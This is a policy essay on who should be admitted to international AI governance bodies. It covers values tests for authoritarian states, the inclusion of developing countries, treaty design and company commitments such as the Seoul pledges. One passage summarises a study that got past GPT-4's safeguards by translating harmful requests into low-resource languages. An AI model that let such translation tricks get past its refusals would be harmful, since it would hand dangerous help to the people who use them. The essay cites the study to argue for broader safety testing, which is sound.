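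A membership test based on a government's use of AI surveillance would be hard to apply. In *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019), Steven Feldstein found the technology in 75 of 176 countries. About half of the advanced democracies used it, compared with 37 per cent of the most closed autocracies, partly because democracies tend to be richer. Having the technology therefore can't be the test. Assessors would need to know whom the police were watching, why, and whether a court could stop them. The most secretive governments are the least likely to disclose this, so a test that required firm proof of abuse would favour them over more open governments such as India's, which has disclosed information in parliament.

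### Legitimacy and selective tests

One argument for a values test is that a seat lends legitimacy. A government that belongs to a body for responsible AI can tell its citizens that other countries accept how it uses the technology. Governments seem to care about this. Apartheid South Africa tried to keep its place in every technical organisation it could, including the Universal Postal Union, for the sake of its international standing, and it fought to keep its rights at the International Atomic Energy Agency (Stone 2023, *Christina L. Davis. 2023. Discriminatory Clubs*). In December 2024 Saudi Arabia hosted the UN's Internet Governance Forum, although more than 100 human-rights groups had objected.

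Governments apply values tests selectively. Freedom House rates Singapore as only partly free, yet the country was a founding member of the Global Partnership on AI, which is committed to shared democratic values. Egypt, which Freedom House rates as not free, adopted the OECD's AI principles in 2021, including the one on human rights and democratic values.

Harvard political scientist Christina Davis (2025) explains in *Who Joins the Club?*, a summary of her book *Discriminatory Clubs*, that states keep the accession rules of international organisations vague on purpose. This leaves them free to admit friends on easy terms and make rivals wait. She found that political alignment predicted membership better than the quality of a country's government or economic policy.

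The most detailed numbers come from *The forces of attraction* (Davis and Pratt, 2020), which covers 231 economic organisations between 1949 and 2014, excluding those that any state could join. Davis and Pratt recorded which countries were members of each organisation in each year, which gave them about 570,000 observations. They measured alignment mainly by the share of an organisation's members that were a country's formal allies, and took account of trade, income, distance and past conflicts.

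A rise of one standard deviation in that share (27 percentage points) was associated with an increase in the probability of membership from 35 to 41 per cent. An alliance with the organisation's largest economy added 12 points. Democracy mattered less, with a gap of two or three points between the most autocratic and the most democratic countries, by a rough calculation from the same model's coefficients. Form of government matters more in the versions that look only at when a country joins. In a separate model that sorted membership decisions by motive, alignment was the better explanation for 44 per cent of decisions and trade ties for the rest.

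These are correlations, and Stone notes that an alliance may stand in for something else that friendly countries share, such as ideology. Stone also notes that, outside the trade regime, the data record when a country joined but not whether it had applied, so a country that stayed out may never have asked to join. The organisations also dealt with economics, not AI. Even so, anyone who expects the members of an AI body to apply a values test evenly needs a reason to think they would behave differently from the members of these 231 organisations.

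Admitting some abusers doesn't make it wrong to exclude others. But it weakens the argument from legitimacy, because membership can only be a sign of good conduct if outsiders believe that members earned it. If the body admits the United Arab Emirates but not China, outsiders will reasonably conclude that membership depends on friendship with the United States.

### The facial-recognition dispute

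Another argument for a values test is that authoritarian members will rewrite the rules. The best-documented attempt to do this in AI took place at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that sets technical standards for telecommunications. Its members include 193 states and about 900 companies, universities and other organisations, according to Wouters in *Corporations and the Making of Public Standards in International Law*. Companies can propose and draft standards, but only governments have a formal vote.

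ITU's record of the draft, *Requirements for face recognition application in visual surveillance systems* (2017), shows that work began in November 2017. Few outsiders noticed until December 2019, when the Financial Times reported that Chinese companies including ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were shaping the agency's surveillance standards. According to ITIF's *Comments to the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2023), the draft required systems to store facial features such as race, skin colour, birthmarks and scars. It also suggested uses, including police checks on people in public places and catching fugitives by comparing "the country's fugitive library with the local population library".

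The companies had a commercial motive too. As Axios' *China's move on face-recognition standards* (2019) explained, China has long tried to write standards that match how its products already work, which gives its companies a head start over competitors. ITIF argues that the danger was limited because ITU standards are voluntary, and the United States or Britain could have ignored this one. Rich countries can do that, but Wouters notes that African states in particular tend to follow ITU standards because they lack the resources to write their own, and that governments in Africa, the Middle East and Asia often adopt them as policy.

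In March 2020 the ITU moved the draft to a slower approval procedure that involves consulting member states. That summer its experts on video surveillance debated what to do with it but reached no consensus, according to ITU (2020). At the April 2021 meeting, members considered a proposal to drop the draft, listed as ITU's *F.FRAVSReqs* (2021), and agreed to stop work on it.

The attempt failed while China was in the organisation and its companies were doing much of the drafting. Huawei had also proposed a new internet protocol that would have given governments and equipment makers more control over the network. That plan failed at the ITU in the same period, after the United States, the EU and others opposed it. ITIF says that companies were late to alert the American government, and that the ITU itself never objected.

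There are two reasons not to be too reassured. First, outsiders could object to the facial-recognition draft only because a newspaper had found out about it. The ITU shows its drafts only to members, and its own staff have said that civil-society groups rarely attend standards meetings. Second, the meeting that dropped the draft also completed three other, less conspicuous standards on surveillance cameras and networks (ITU, 2021), and by January 2022 an expert from China Telecom was co-chairing the group responsible (ITU, 2022).

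Those other standards may be harmless, since a specification for testing a camera network is very different from a database sorted by race. But the episode suggests that the protection against rule capture came from publicity and scrutiny by other governments. A values test for membership would have provided neither, and the same draft would have gone to an organisation with fewer objectors.

*China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a more hawkish starting point. Wong and Fedasiuk warn that China's AI rules treat safety largely as the security of the regime. One Chinese benchmark for safe models, for example, has a category for politically sensitive content, including territorial sovereignty and historical issues. If such rules spread, American companies would face higher costs and political dilemmas abroad.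 They recommend that the United States take part in multilateral bodies and argue there.

### Authoritarian members of the Human Rights Council

The UN Human Rights Council provides better support for the fear of capture. The General Assembly elects its 47 members by secret ballot, and the resolution that created the council requires governments to consider each candidate's human-rights record. Despite this nominal values test, the Assembly elected China, Cuba and Russia in October 2020, though it rejected Saudi Arabia.

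Two years later the council voted by 19 to 17, with 11 abstentions, against debating the UN's report on Xinjiang. The votes against included China, Kazakhstan, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Without its authoritarian members the council would almost certainly have held the debate. However, some elected governments, including Indonesia and Senegal, also voted no, and India, Brazil and Mexico abstained. A membership test based on form of government would have removed much of the opposition, but the remaining members would not all have been reliable critics.

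Such a test would also have to be repeated. Anna Meyerrose and Irfan Nooruddin argue in *Trojan Horses in Liberal International Organizations?* that governments dismantling democracy at home undermine the council from within. These states typically joined international organisations as democracies, so they would have passed a test when they joined. Removing a member later is difficult. The General Assembly suspended Libya from the council in 2011 and Russia in 2022, but Russia had by then invaded Ukraine, and the vote to suspend it was 93 to 24 with 58 abstentions.

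Authoritarian governments sometimes initiate treaties themselves. In 2019 China and Russia sponsored a UN resolution that led to negotiations on a cybercrime convention, despite opposition from the United States and the EU. Diya sees this as part of a pattern in which terms such as "cybercrime" and "information security" make political control sound like ordinary law enforcement. The democracies that had opposed the negotiations then joined them and limited the damage by winning safeguards that the first Russian draft had lacked. The General Assembly adopted the convention in December 2024, but human-rights groups still think it gives governments too much power to collect evidence across borders.

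### China's case for equal membership

The main objection to excluding authoritarian states to protect the rules is that they can set up their own governance bodies. China makes its case for doing so in several official documents. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 holds that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, "regardless of their size, strength, or social system". Chinese officials use "social system" to mean a country's political and economic order, so the phrase is aimed at values tests. The initiative also makes the objection to exclusive groups that China raised against Pax Silica in 2026, and it calls on AI suppliers to respect the sovereignty and obey the laws of the countries they sell to.

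China had been moving towards this position for several years. *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance* (Qiao-Franco and van Beek, 2025) quotes earlier Chinese statements in favour of "true multilateralism" and against "exclusive blocs". It also reports that Chinese scholars see the West as an unwilling partner, and that many recommend turning to developing countries instead. Guey and colleagues note that the principles of the action plan China published in July 2025, when it proposed WAICO, include respect for sovereignty, a focus on development, fairness and inclusiveness, and safety and controllability.

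Part of this case is sound. The UN Charter rests on the sovereign equality of its members, and Davis's research supports the suspicion that clubs use membership criteria to favour friends. But equal sovereignty does not oblige a group of states to admit every other state. China belongs to BRICS, which chooses its members. The principle also protects governments rather than the people they govern, so China's equal right to develop AI does not help a Uyghur whom the police track with facial recognition.

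It is less clear that exclusion drives China to build rival bodies. China had a real grievance when it founded the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which opened in 2016, because the US Congress had held up a reform that would give it more votes at the International Monetary Fund. But in AI, China created WAICO even though it had a seat at the Bletchley summit and full membership of the UN's new bodies. Admitting China to every AI body would probably not have prevented this.

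A Western values test for membership may push developing countries towards China's WAICO, since those that fail the test, or expect to, have less reason to stay out. Carnegie (2024), in *The Role of Rivals in International Organizations*, notes research suggesting that China offers membership of its own organisations to win over countries with which it has weak ties, whereas Western organisations tend to reward existing friends. If so, a test that turns away undecided countries would help China recruit them.

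### Trading admission for reform

A values test could also improve a government's behaviour if the government wants a seat enough to change. The best precedent is the EU. In the 1990s and early 2000s, countries in central and eastern Europe changed their laws on courts, minorities and elections to join. But EU membership brought subsidies, open markets and the right to work abroad. An AI body that offers only a place in a discussion has little to give in return for reform, and Davis warns against expecting much from states that join mainly for status.

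Members also tend to lose leverage over a government once they admit it. Carnegie points out that a government may reform insincerely, or a new one may reverse the reforms, and that members then have few tools left. Hungary joined the EU in 2004 as a democracy and has since used its vote to block common positions. In 1989 China was close to joining the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, but the talks stopped after the army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square. China joined the agreement's successor, the World Trade Organization, in 2001 without having become more democratic. Some advocates had hoped that membership would bring China closer to international norms, even on human rights.

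Researchers have looked for this kind of effect in human-rights treaties, which any government may join and which specify what it should do. Emilie Hafner-Burton and Kiyoteru Tsutsui, in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (2005), compared governments' treaty commitments with their repression scores from 1976 to 1999. Joining treaties was not associated with better treatment of citizens, and was sometimes associated with worse. They called this a paradox of empty promises, because they also found that countries whose citizens had more ties to international civil-society groups did improve. Their follow-up, *Justice Lost!* (2007), found that treaties did not improve the treatment of people under the most repressive governments, even many years after ratification.

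Dictatorships that practised torture were more likely to join the UN Convention against Torture than dictatorships that did not. James Vreeland's *Political Institutions and Human Rights* (2008) argues that dictatorships with several political parties face more open opposition and so torture more people, but that the parties are also strong enough to win small concessions, such as the signing of a treaty. Where there is only one party or none, fewer people dare to oppose the government, so it tortures less and has no need to make the concession. On this account, signing reflects domestic politics more than any intention to stop torture.

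Later studies found more evidence that human-rights treaties help. Beth Simmons, in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), found that they helped in countries that were partly democratic or in transition, where people could use them in court or in a campaign, but made little difference in stable autocracies. Christopher Fariss challenged the data used to measure abuse in *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time* (2014). Countries' scores come from annual reports by Amnesty International and the US State Department, whose writers have become better at finding abuse and stricter in judging it, so the same conduct gets a worse score in 1999 than in 1979. Since countries also joined more treaties over those years, the treaties looked useless or harmful. Once Fariss adjusted for the changing standard, joining the torture convention was associated with better treatment. David Cingranelli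 and Mikhail Filippov replied in 2018 that the improvement Fariss found depended on how his model used records of mass killings.

Researchers still dispute the average effect of human-rights treaties, but the differences between countries matter more here. In Simmons's account, treaties work through courts and campaigners, so they are unlikely to reform a government that has shut down both. They then mostly bind the states that needed them least. This is an argument against admitting a repressive government in the hope that membership will change it, and against a values test that a government can pass by signing a treaty.

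Governments may have more influence over human rights in friendly states than in others. Rochelle Terman and Erik Voeten, in *The Relational Politics of Shaming* (2018), studied the reviews that UN members give one another's human-rights records. Governments went easier on their strategic partners, but when they did criticise a partner, it was more likely to accept the recommendation. If the same is true of AI, the United States has a better chance of changing surveillance in the Gulf than in China. Pax Silica would be a natural place to try, but the coalition has not made such changes a condition of membership.

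### The national-security exemption

The Council of Europe's AI convention comes closest to a values test with legal force. Its parties must ensure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. But Article 3 lets a party exempt AI activities related to protecting its national security interests, and the treaty excludes national defence entirely.

Exempt activities must still comply with international human-rights law and respect the country's democratic institutions. These conditions add little, because human-rights law binds the parties anyway. According to the treaty's official commentary, the treaty still covers ordinary police work, provided national security is not at stake. Each government first decides for itself whether national security is at stake, and the convention creates no international court to overrule that decision.

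The gap is understandable. Governments will not describe their intelligence methods to other governments at a conference, and the United States and several European states would probably not have signed without an exemption. A narrower treaty that they accept may still protect people when an algorithm wrongly denies them welfare benefits or a job.

But governments usually cite security to justify watching the people most exposed to AI repression. Amnesty International's *Automated Apartheid* (2023) reported that Israeli forces used a facial-recognition system called Red Wolf to scan Palestinians at checkpoints in Hebron without their consent. The Israeli military described its work there as necessary security operations. Israel has signed the convention, but could class the checkpoints as a matter of national security or defence. China, which has not signed, describes its campaign in Xinjiang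 as counter-terrorism.

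## States without advanced AI industries

Most of the states missing from AI bodies are absent because the older bodies grew out of groups that never included them. These states are not rivals of the governments that run the bodies, and nobody has assessed their human-rights records. According to the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), 118 of the UN's 193 member states took part in none of seven prominent AI initiatives, while seven states took part in all of them.

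The seven initiatives were the OECD's AI principles, the G20's AI principles, the committee that drafted the Council of Europe's convention, a ministerial declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, a statement by G7 ministers, and the declarations from the Bletchley and Seoul summits. The absent states included 48 of 54 in Africa, 44 of 54 in Asia and the Pacific, and 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean. The two UN groups that cover Europe and most other Western countries have 52 members, and only one was absent.

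The choice of initiatives partly determined the result. Only G7 members could endorse the G7 statement, so at most seven states could have taken part in every initiative. Without that statement, the number would have been nine. The figure of 118 would have stayed the same, but it covers only initiatives outside the UN. The advisory body left out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions from 2024, which had the support of almost every government. The 118 states had therefore taken some part in AI diplomacy, although they had joined none of the initiatives counted.

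Some of this has changed since 2024. The UN's Global Dialogue, which is open to all 118, first met in July 2026 and discussed the scientific panel's early findings (Yao, *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, a 2026 report from Fudan University in Shanghai). WAICO's first 29 signatories included ten African and twelve Asian countries (AsiaOne, *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body*, 2026). Representatives of countries including Togo, Sudan and Brunei attended a further signing two weeks later (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives*, 2026).

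Far fewer states have the right to receive technical information. Kenya was the only African country among the ten founding members of the network of AI safety institutes, and none came from Latin America. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) says that India and the African Union helped shape the outcome of the Paris summit, but that more than 100 countries still have no meaningful voice.

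### The case for including them

The usual objection to including these states is that larger groups negotiate slowly and produce weak rules. Adan describes the reasoning behind this objection, but disagrees with it, in *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, written shortly before the Bletchley summit. Supporters of the objection argue that small groups of similar countries agree more quickly, and that most of the danger comes from the few countries with leading AI companies. If those countries agree on good rules, others may adopt them later, just as more than 130 countries eventually joined a minimum corporate tax plan that began in the OECD and the G20.

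One argument for giving these states a seat is that their people live with the effects of AI built elsewhere. IISD's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Makes Proposals to Govern AI for Humanity* quotes a UN press release warning that those effects "risk being imposed on most people without their having any say". This is a good argument for a right to be heard, which places little burden on other members. A body can limit speaking time, take written comments or let the African Union speak for its 55 members. It is a weaker argument for a veto, because the same people also suffer when a single government holds up a useful rule.

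Hearing from more countries can also improve the rules. Adan points out that some have experienced problems that rich countries seldom meet. One example is that a model's safeguards may work less well in some languages. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Guarani. By trying several of these languages, they got past the safeguards of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, 79 per cent of the time. A testing body whose members all work in English could easily miss this weakness.

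A different argument is that a state without an AI industry may later become dangerous or important, because development gets cheaper and knowledge spreads. Adan cites biological design tools, which need relatively little computing power and could help people anywhere make weapons if a single country let someone publish them. A country can also become important by hosting computers owned by others, and Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, expects companies to look for places with permissive rules.

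A small body could keep its talks manageable by admitting each country only when it became relevant. But by then a company may have built a data centre there, and strict rules could reduce the host government's tax revenue. Adan also warns that early agreements can lock in a framing, such as an emphasis on stopping technology from spreading, that developing countries see as a threat to their growth. Among the 118 states, early admission is therefore most useful for likely hosts of large data centres and less urgent for those with little electricity to offer.

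Finally, governments may not keep rules that they had no part in making. Adan cites two failed treaties as warnings: the Multilateral Agreement on Investment, which OECD members negotiated in the 1990s, and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement of 2011. These are poor examples, because the decisive opposition to both came from within the negotiating group. France pulled out of the investment talks in 1998, and the European Parliament rejected the counterfeiting treaty in 2012 by 478 votes to 39.

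Governments and companies also follow rules they didn't help write when they benefit from doing so. Companies outside the EU comply with its privacy law because they want European customers, and a government that wants American chips may accept American conditions. A sense of ownership over the rules probably matters more for duties that other countries can't easily observe or reward, such as reporting an accident at a local laboratory. A government that resents the rules can neglect these duties for years before anyone notices.

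Large memberships do not necessarily slow talks. The UN's 193 members agreed in principle on the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue in September 2024 and settled the details in less than a year. The Council of Europe's much smaller committee took about two years to write its convention, although that was a binding treaty. Chatham House, a British think tank, blames competition between the United States and China for the standstill in global talks. The United States has no incentive to constrain its AI companies by treaty, and China cannot accept outside access to its companies' model weights. Excluding 118 other states would not remove either obstacle.

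The complaint about weak rules is more serious. The UN's members agreed fairly quickly on two bodies that cannot make anyone do anything.

### Breadth, depth and separate obligations

Political scientists call this problem the breadth-depth trade-off. Breadth is the number of members, and depth is how far an agreement moves them from what they would have done anyway. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom set out a well-known version in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998). In their model, members vote on one rule for everybody, so admitting reluctant states weakens the rule. They recommended starting with committed states and admitting others as they become willing to accept a strict rule.

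Five states might disagree about how many weeks of outside testing a powerful AI model needs before its release. Without a treaty, A would require 10 weeks, B 8, C 6, D 4 and E 2. If all five vote on a common rule, they will settle on C's 6 weeks, because a majority would reject anything longer or shorter. If only A, B and C take part, B's preference is in the middle, so the smaller group adopts a stricter rule of 8 weeks.

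Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, replied that the trade-off comes from assuming that every member must adopt the same policy. If members can accept different obligations, a reluctant state can do a little more than before without lowering the other members' obligations.

The same five states can show this. Suppose each week of testing that a state adds is worth 1 to every other state, since dangerous models cross borders. Suppose also that going d weeks beyond its own preference costs a state d². If n members each add d weeks, each of them gains:

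gain = (n − 1)d − d²

The gain is largest when d = (n − 1)/2. Five members would therefore add two weeks each and gain 4, while three members would add one week each and gain 1.

| Weeks of testing | No treaty | One rule, all five | One rule, club of three | Separate duties, all five | Separate duties, club of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | 8 | 12 | 11 |
| B | 8 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 9 |
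| C | 6 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| D | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| E | 2 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 30 | 30 | 30 | 40 | 33 |

Neither common rule increases the total amount of testing. The tie is exact only because the numbers are evenly spaced, but the more general cause is that a single rule lets the strictest states test less. With separate duties, admitting D and E makes even A stricter, because A now has four partners that will test more in return for its own extra testing.

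Gilligan's own example is about pollution. Four states would each emit 1 unit without a treaty and a fifth would emit 2, for a total of 6. A treaty among all five cuts the total to about 2.2, whereas a treaty that leaves out the heaviest polluter cuts it only to about 3.5. The heaviest polluter gets the easiest terms in the full treaty, cutting its emissions by a third while three of the others cut theirs by almost 90 per cent. Governments that had to explain this to their voters might find the treaty hard to ratify.

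Even with separate duties, a state can still be tempted to stay out. If A, B, C and D went ahead alone, each would add 1.5 weeks. E would then gain 6 without any effort, compared with 4 if it signed. Gilligan avoids this problem by assuming that the treaty takes effect only if every invited state accepts, but acknowledges that real treaties seldom require this.

The example also assumes that more testing in one country can make up for less in another. This is wrong for some of the worst risks. If four states forbid the publication of a model that could help someone make a pathogen and a fifth allows it, anyone can download the model from the fifth. Everyone's safety then depends on the laxest state. Neither an agreement among only the committed states nor a treaty that gives the laxest state an easier rule solves this problem. Such risks call for a short list of identical prohibitions that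 every capable state accepts, so the trade-off between strict rules and wide participation again applies in full.

Research on other kinds of agreement suggests that the trade-off between depth and breadth of participation applies in some cases but not all. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that it affects the first trade agreement among a group of states but don't expect it in later ones. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, object that depth has several dimensions, including how specific the obligations are. For example, an agreement can set precise rules for reporting accidents while leaving its other obligations vague.

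Thompson and Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, observe that a uniform deal wastes incentives on states that would have complied for less, while individual deals multiply the work of negotiating. There are 18,528 possible pairs among 193 states. A practical compromise is to sort states into a few classes and set duties for each class.

The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, started fairly small, as Downs and colleagues would advise, and gave states separate duties of the kind Gilligan describes. Gilligan notes that it came into force in 1989 with 29 states and the European Community, which together accounted for 82 per cent of the world's consumption of CFCs, the main chemicals it controlled. Developing countries that used little of these chemicals had ten extra years to comply. The protocol also needed money to bring in China and India,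 which stayed out until the members agreed in 1990 to create a fund to help poorer countries pay for substitutes. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and every UN member now belongs.

### What these states want and what the AI bodies offer

Developing countries mostly want help with using and building AI. Yao writes that they lack infrastructure, affordable access to technology, models that work well in local languages, expertise in governance and influence over international rules. Some are already spending heavily on their own plans. Brazil intends to invest about 4 billion dollars over four years, and India is building datasets in more than 22 of its languages.

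In *Pragmatic pluralism* (2025), Turobov, Coyle and Harding at the University of Cambridge analysed 327 policy documents from the African Union, the G20 and two Asia-Pacific groups, ASEAN and APEC. They found similar priorities and argue that different rules can achieve similar results. To reduce bias in AI systems, for instance, APEC favours supervised trials, while the African Union wants training data that represent Africans. This gives limited support to the idea of separate obligations, because policy documents show what governments intend, not whether it works. *Pragmatic pluralism* also describes these groups as securing compliance through training and technical help rather than punishment.

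WAICO's stated aims match this demand closely. According to Forum Macao, a body for trade between China and Portuguese-speaking countries, they include technology exchange, joint research and more equal access to AI. After China ratified the founding agreement, EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported that the organisation would focus on practical partnerships and on building capacity in developing countries.

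China has made the most concrete offer so far. Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years, China Economic Review reported. If China divided them equally among the 118 states in the UN's count, each could send about eight people a year. That could make a real difference to a small ministry but would not be enough to build an AI industry.

The UN offers all its members a voice but has little money. Its advisory body proposed a training network and a global fund for AI. Secretary-General António Guterres has since sent the General Assembly a report on voluntary ways to fund such work, according to the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025). In February 2026 he asked for 3 billion dollars. Chesterman, who was the advisory body's principal researcher, recalls "no appetite and even less money" for anything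 ambitious at the UN's 2024 summit.

The United States mainly offers trade and investment. Members of Pax Silica can hope for American data centres and easier access to advanced chips, although the declaration guarantees neither. Under a separate programme that Donald Trump created in July 2025, the US government helps to finance exports of complete packages of American chips, models and software. These are probably the most valuable goods on offer, but a poor country without minerals, capital or a large market has little to bargain with.

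Governments can obtain a good model without joining an international agreement, because Chinese developers publish the weights of theirs. Yao describes a Malaysian company, Skyvast Cloud, that runs DeepSeek's open models on Chinese chips. Computing power, electricity and trained people are still scarce. Supplying them carries the same risk as earlier nuclear aid programmes, because help that lets a country run a hospital system can also let it do something dangerous. The recipient also becomes a host for computing power, so its laws matter to other countries. Suppliers therefore have good reason to ask for something in return, such as regular reports on who is renting the machines.

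## Companies as participants

A government that wants to know who is renting a data centre, or what a new model can do, usually has to ask a company. As Chesterman points out, private firms decide what frontier AI to build, how quickly and with what safeguards, and when to release it. They also hold the models and most of the test results, and employ many of the people who can interpret them.

A model's developer is normally the first to find out that it is dangerous. In 2026 Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of previously unknown flaws in nearly every major operating system and browser and wrote working programs to exploit them, some for less than 50 dollars a run. These figures come from the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk.

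Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimates that international rules for frontier AI could focus on five to ten companies, because hardly any others can afford the computing power. The estimate depends on the best models continuing to need ever more computing power.

### Four roles for a company

| Role | What the company can do | What it owes | Example |
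|---|---|---|---|
| Expert witness | speak and submit evidence | honest answers | company heads at Bletchley |
| Signatory | help to word a promise and sign it | what it promised, often with no penalty | Seoul commitments |
| Voting member | help to decide the rules | whatever the body decides | employers in the International Labour Organization |
| Regulated party | comment, if the law allows | compliance, with penalties | model providers under the EU AI Act |

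A company can have several of these roles at once. The riskiest combination is being subject to rules and voting on them, because the company then helps decide how strictly it can be regulated.

Few international bodies go further than the ITU and give private interests a vote, but the International Labour Organization, founded in 1919, does. Each country sends four delegates, two representing the government, one representing employers and one representing workers, and each votes independently. Employers therefore face an organised group with opposing interests. An AI body that gave developers votes would need a similar counterweight, and no organisation obviously represents everyone a model might harm.

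Governments can regulate companies without making them participants in international governance. Belfield lists four things governments can demand of developers: notice before a large training run, details of their security, reports on big data centres and large foreign cloud jobs, and the results of safety tests. A treaty can oblige states to impose such duties at home. Without national laws, an international agreement has little power over companies. Chesterman notes that in the UN's 2024 Global Digital Compact, states made commitments about their own laws but only "call[ed] on" technology companies to respect human rights.

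### The Seoul commitments and their Chinese counterpart

The Seoul summit tried to bring companies in as signatories. On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine were American, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Two came from the United Arab Emirates: G42, whose chairman is the country's national security adviser, and the Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the sixteen, but two more, MiniMax and 01.AI, were among four companies that signed later.

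Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The commitments, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), require each framework to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" and to explain what the company would do if it reached one. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

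Companies were also to give "trusted actors", including their home governments, details that were too sensitive to publish. OpenAI would thus share such details with the US government, and Zhipu with the Chinese government. Neither government would necessarily learn more than the public about the other country's companies.

Zhipu signed even though the Chinese government did not sign the ministers' statement at the same summit. A company can sometimes join an international commitment when its government is not ready or willing to join one.

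Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent and DeepSeek, signed their own commitments in December 2024. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, thinks the Seoul text directly inspired these commitments because the wording is so similar. The signatories of both texts promised to test their models by trying to make them misbehave, and to disclose the models' limits.

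However, the Chinese commitments contain no promise to stop. Companies need only define "realistic safety risk baselines", according to the translation in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024). The commitments cover data and infrastructure protection in more detail than Seoul's, and they include open-source releases. Singer suggests that Beijing may have found red lines too restrictive when it wanted AI to help the economy. The government was closely involved, since the alliance that organised the commitments works under the industry ministry's guidance.

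### Whether companies kept their promises

By late 2025, twelve of the twenty Seoul signatories had published a framework, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models. Three had done so before the summit. G42 kept its promise to publish one, but the Technology Innovation Institute, Mistral, Inflection AI and the three Chinese companies did not. IBM and Samsung issued other documents, which METR did not count. The Future of Life Institute, using evidence up to June 2026, still found no published framework from Mistral or Zhipu (now Z.ai).

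The published frameworks commit companies to little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, Cohere came last with 8, and the median was 18. A company that matched its best competitor on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so impossible standards don't fully explain the low scores. Many of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, which makes it hard to tell whether a company has broken a commitment. The scores measure what companies wrote down, and their actual practice could be better or worse.

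Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also all diluted or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model became too dangerous, according to the Future of Life Institute. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced binding commitments with recommendations for the whole industry, which it did not promise to follow alone. The institute wants a ban on superintelligence, and one of its 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed the statement calling for one, so it is not a neutral judge. But anyone can check whether a framework exists, and Anthropic itself published its policy change.

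Other voluntary promises have a similar record. Four developers promised access for the testing plan agreed at Bletchley, but Politico reported the following April that three had not yet given it to Britain's institute, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study in which companies did best on measures such as watermarking AI-generated content and worst on securing model weights. Companies, like the states that sign undemanding treaties, seem to keep the promises that are easiest to keep. Watermarks are fairly cheap and customers can see the benefit, whereas strong security is expensive and mostly invisible.

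Some of these promises are becoming legal duties. Stelling and colleagues note that California requires large developers to publish frameworks and can fine them up to a million dollars each time they violate their own framework. Mistral has signed the EU's code of practice, which requires it to give the regulator a framework even if it doesn't publish one.

The Chinese commitments are harder to check from outside. A state-linked institute tests Chinese companies' models and has found serious risks, but ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that the institute mostly withholds the models' names.

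### The case for a company seat

Companies have information that governments need, which is a good reason to hear from them but not to give them a vote. A company can explain a test result as a witness without helping to decide the rules, and a regulator can demand the result if the company is unwilling to discuss it.

Speed is another advantage. The Seoul commitments were ready about six months after Bletchley, while the Council of Europe took much longer to finish its convention. A company can also change a model's safeguards within days of learning about a problem. But the Seoul companies took much longer to carry out their commitments than to sign them, which partly offset the time saved in negotiation.

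Companies also have to carry out the rules, and their engineers can warn negotiators that a proposed threshold is impossible to measure. Such thresholds are hard to define. Every company in Stelling and colleagues' study scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, and an AI body that excluded developers could easily do worse. It could address this by publishing drafts for comment, as the EU did with its code of practice.

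### Conflicts of interest and regulatory capture

A company that gives advice on safety usually has a commercial interest in the outcome. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, urged the US Senate to require licences for advanced AI. Two years later he told lawmakers that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership, according to the Future of Life Institute. He may have changed his mind for good reasons, but an international body relying on his advice would have received opposite recommendations.

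Companies also have no public mandate. Their directors answer to shareholders or trustees, and people who lose a job or a relative because of an AI model cannot vote those directors out. Authoritarian governments have no electoral mandate either, but they are at least responsible under international law for what happens on their territory.

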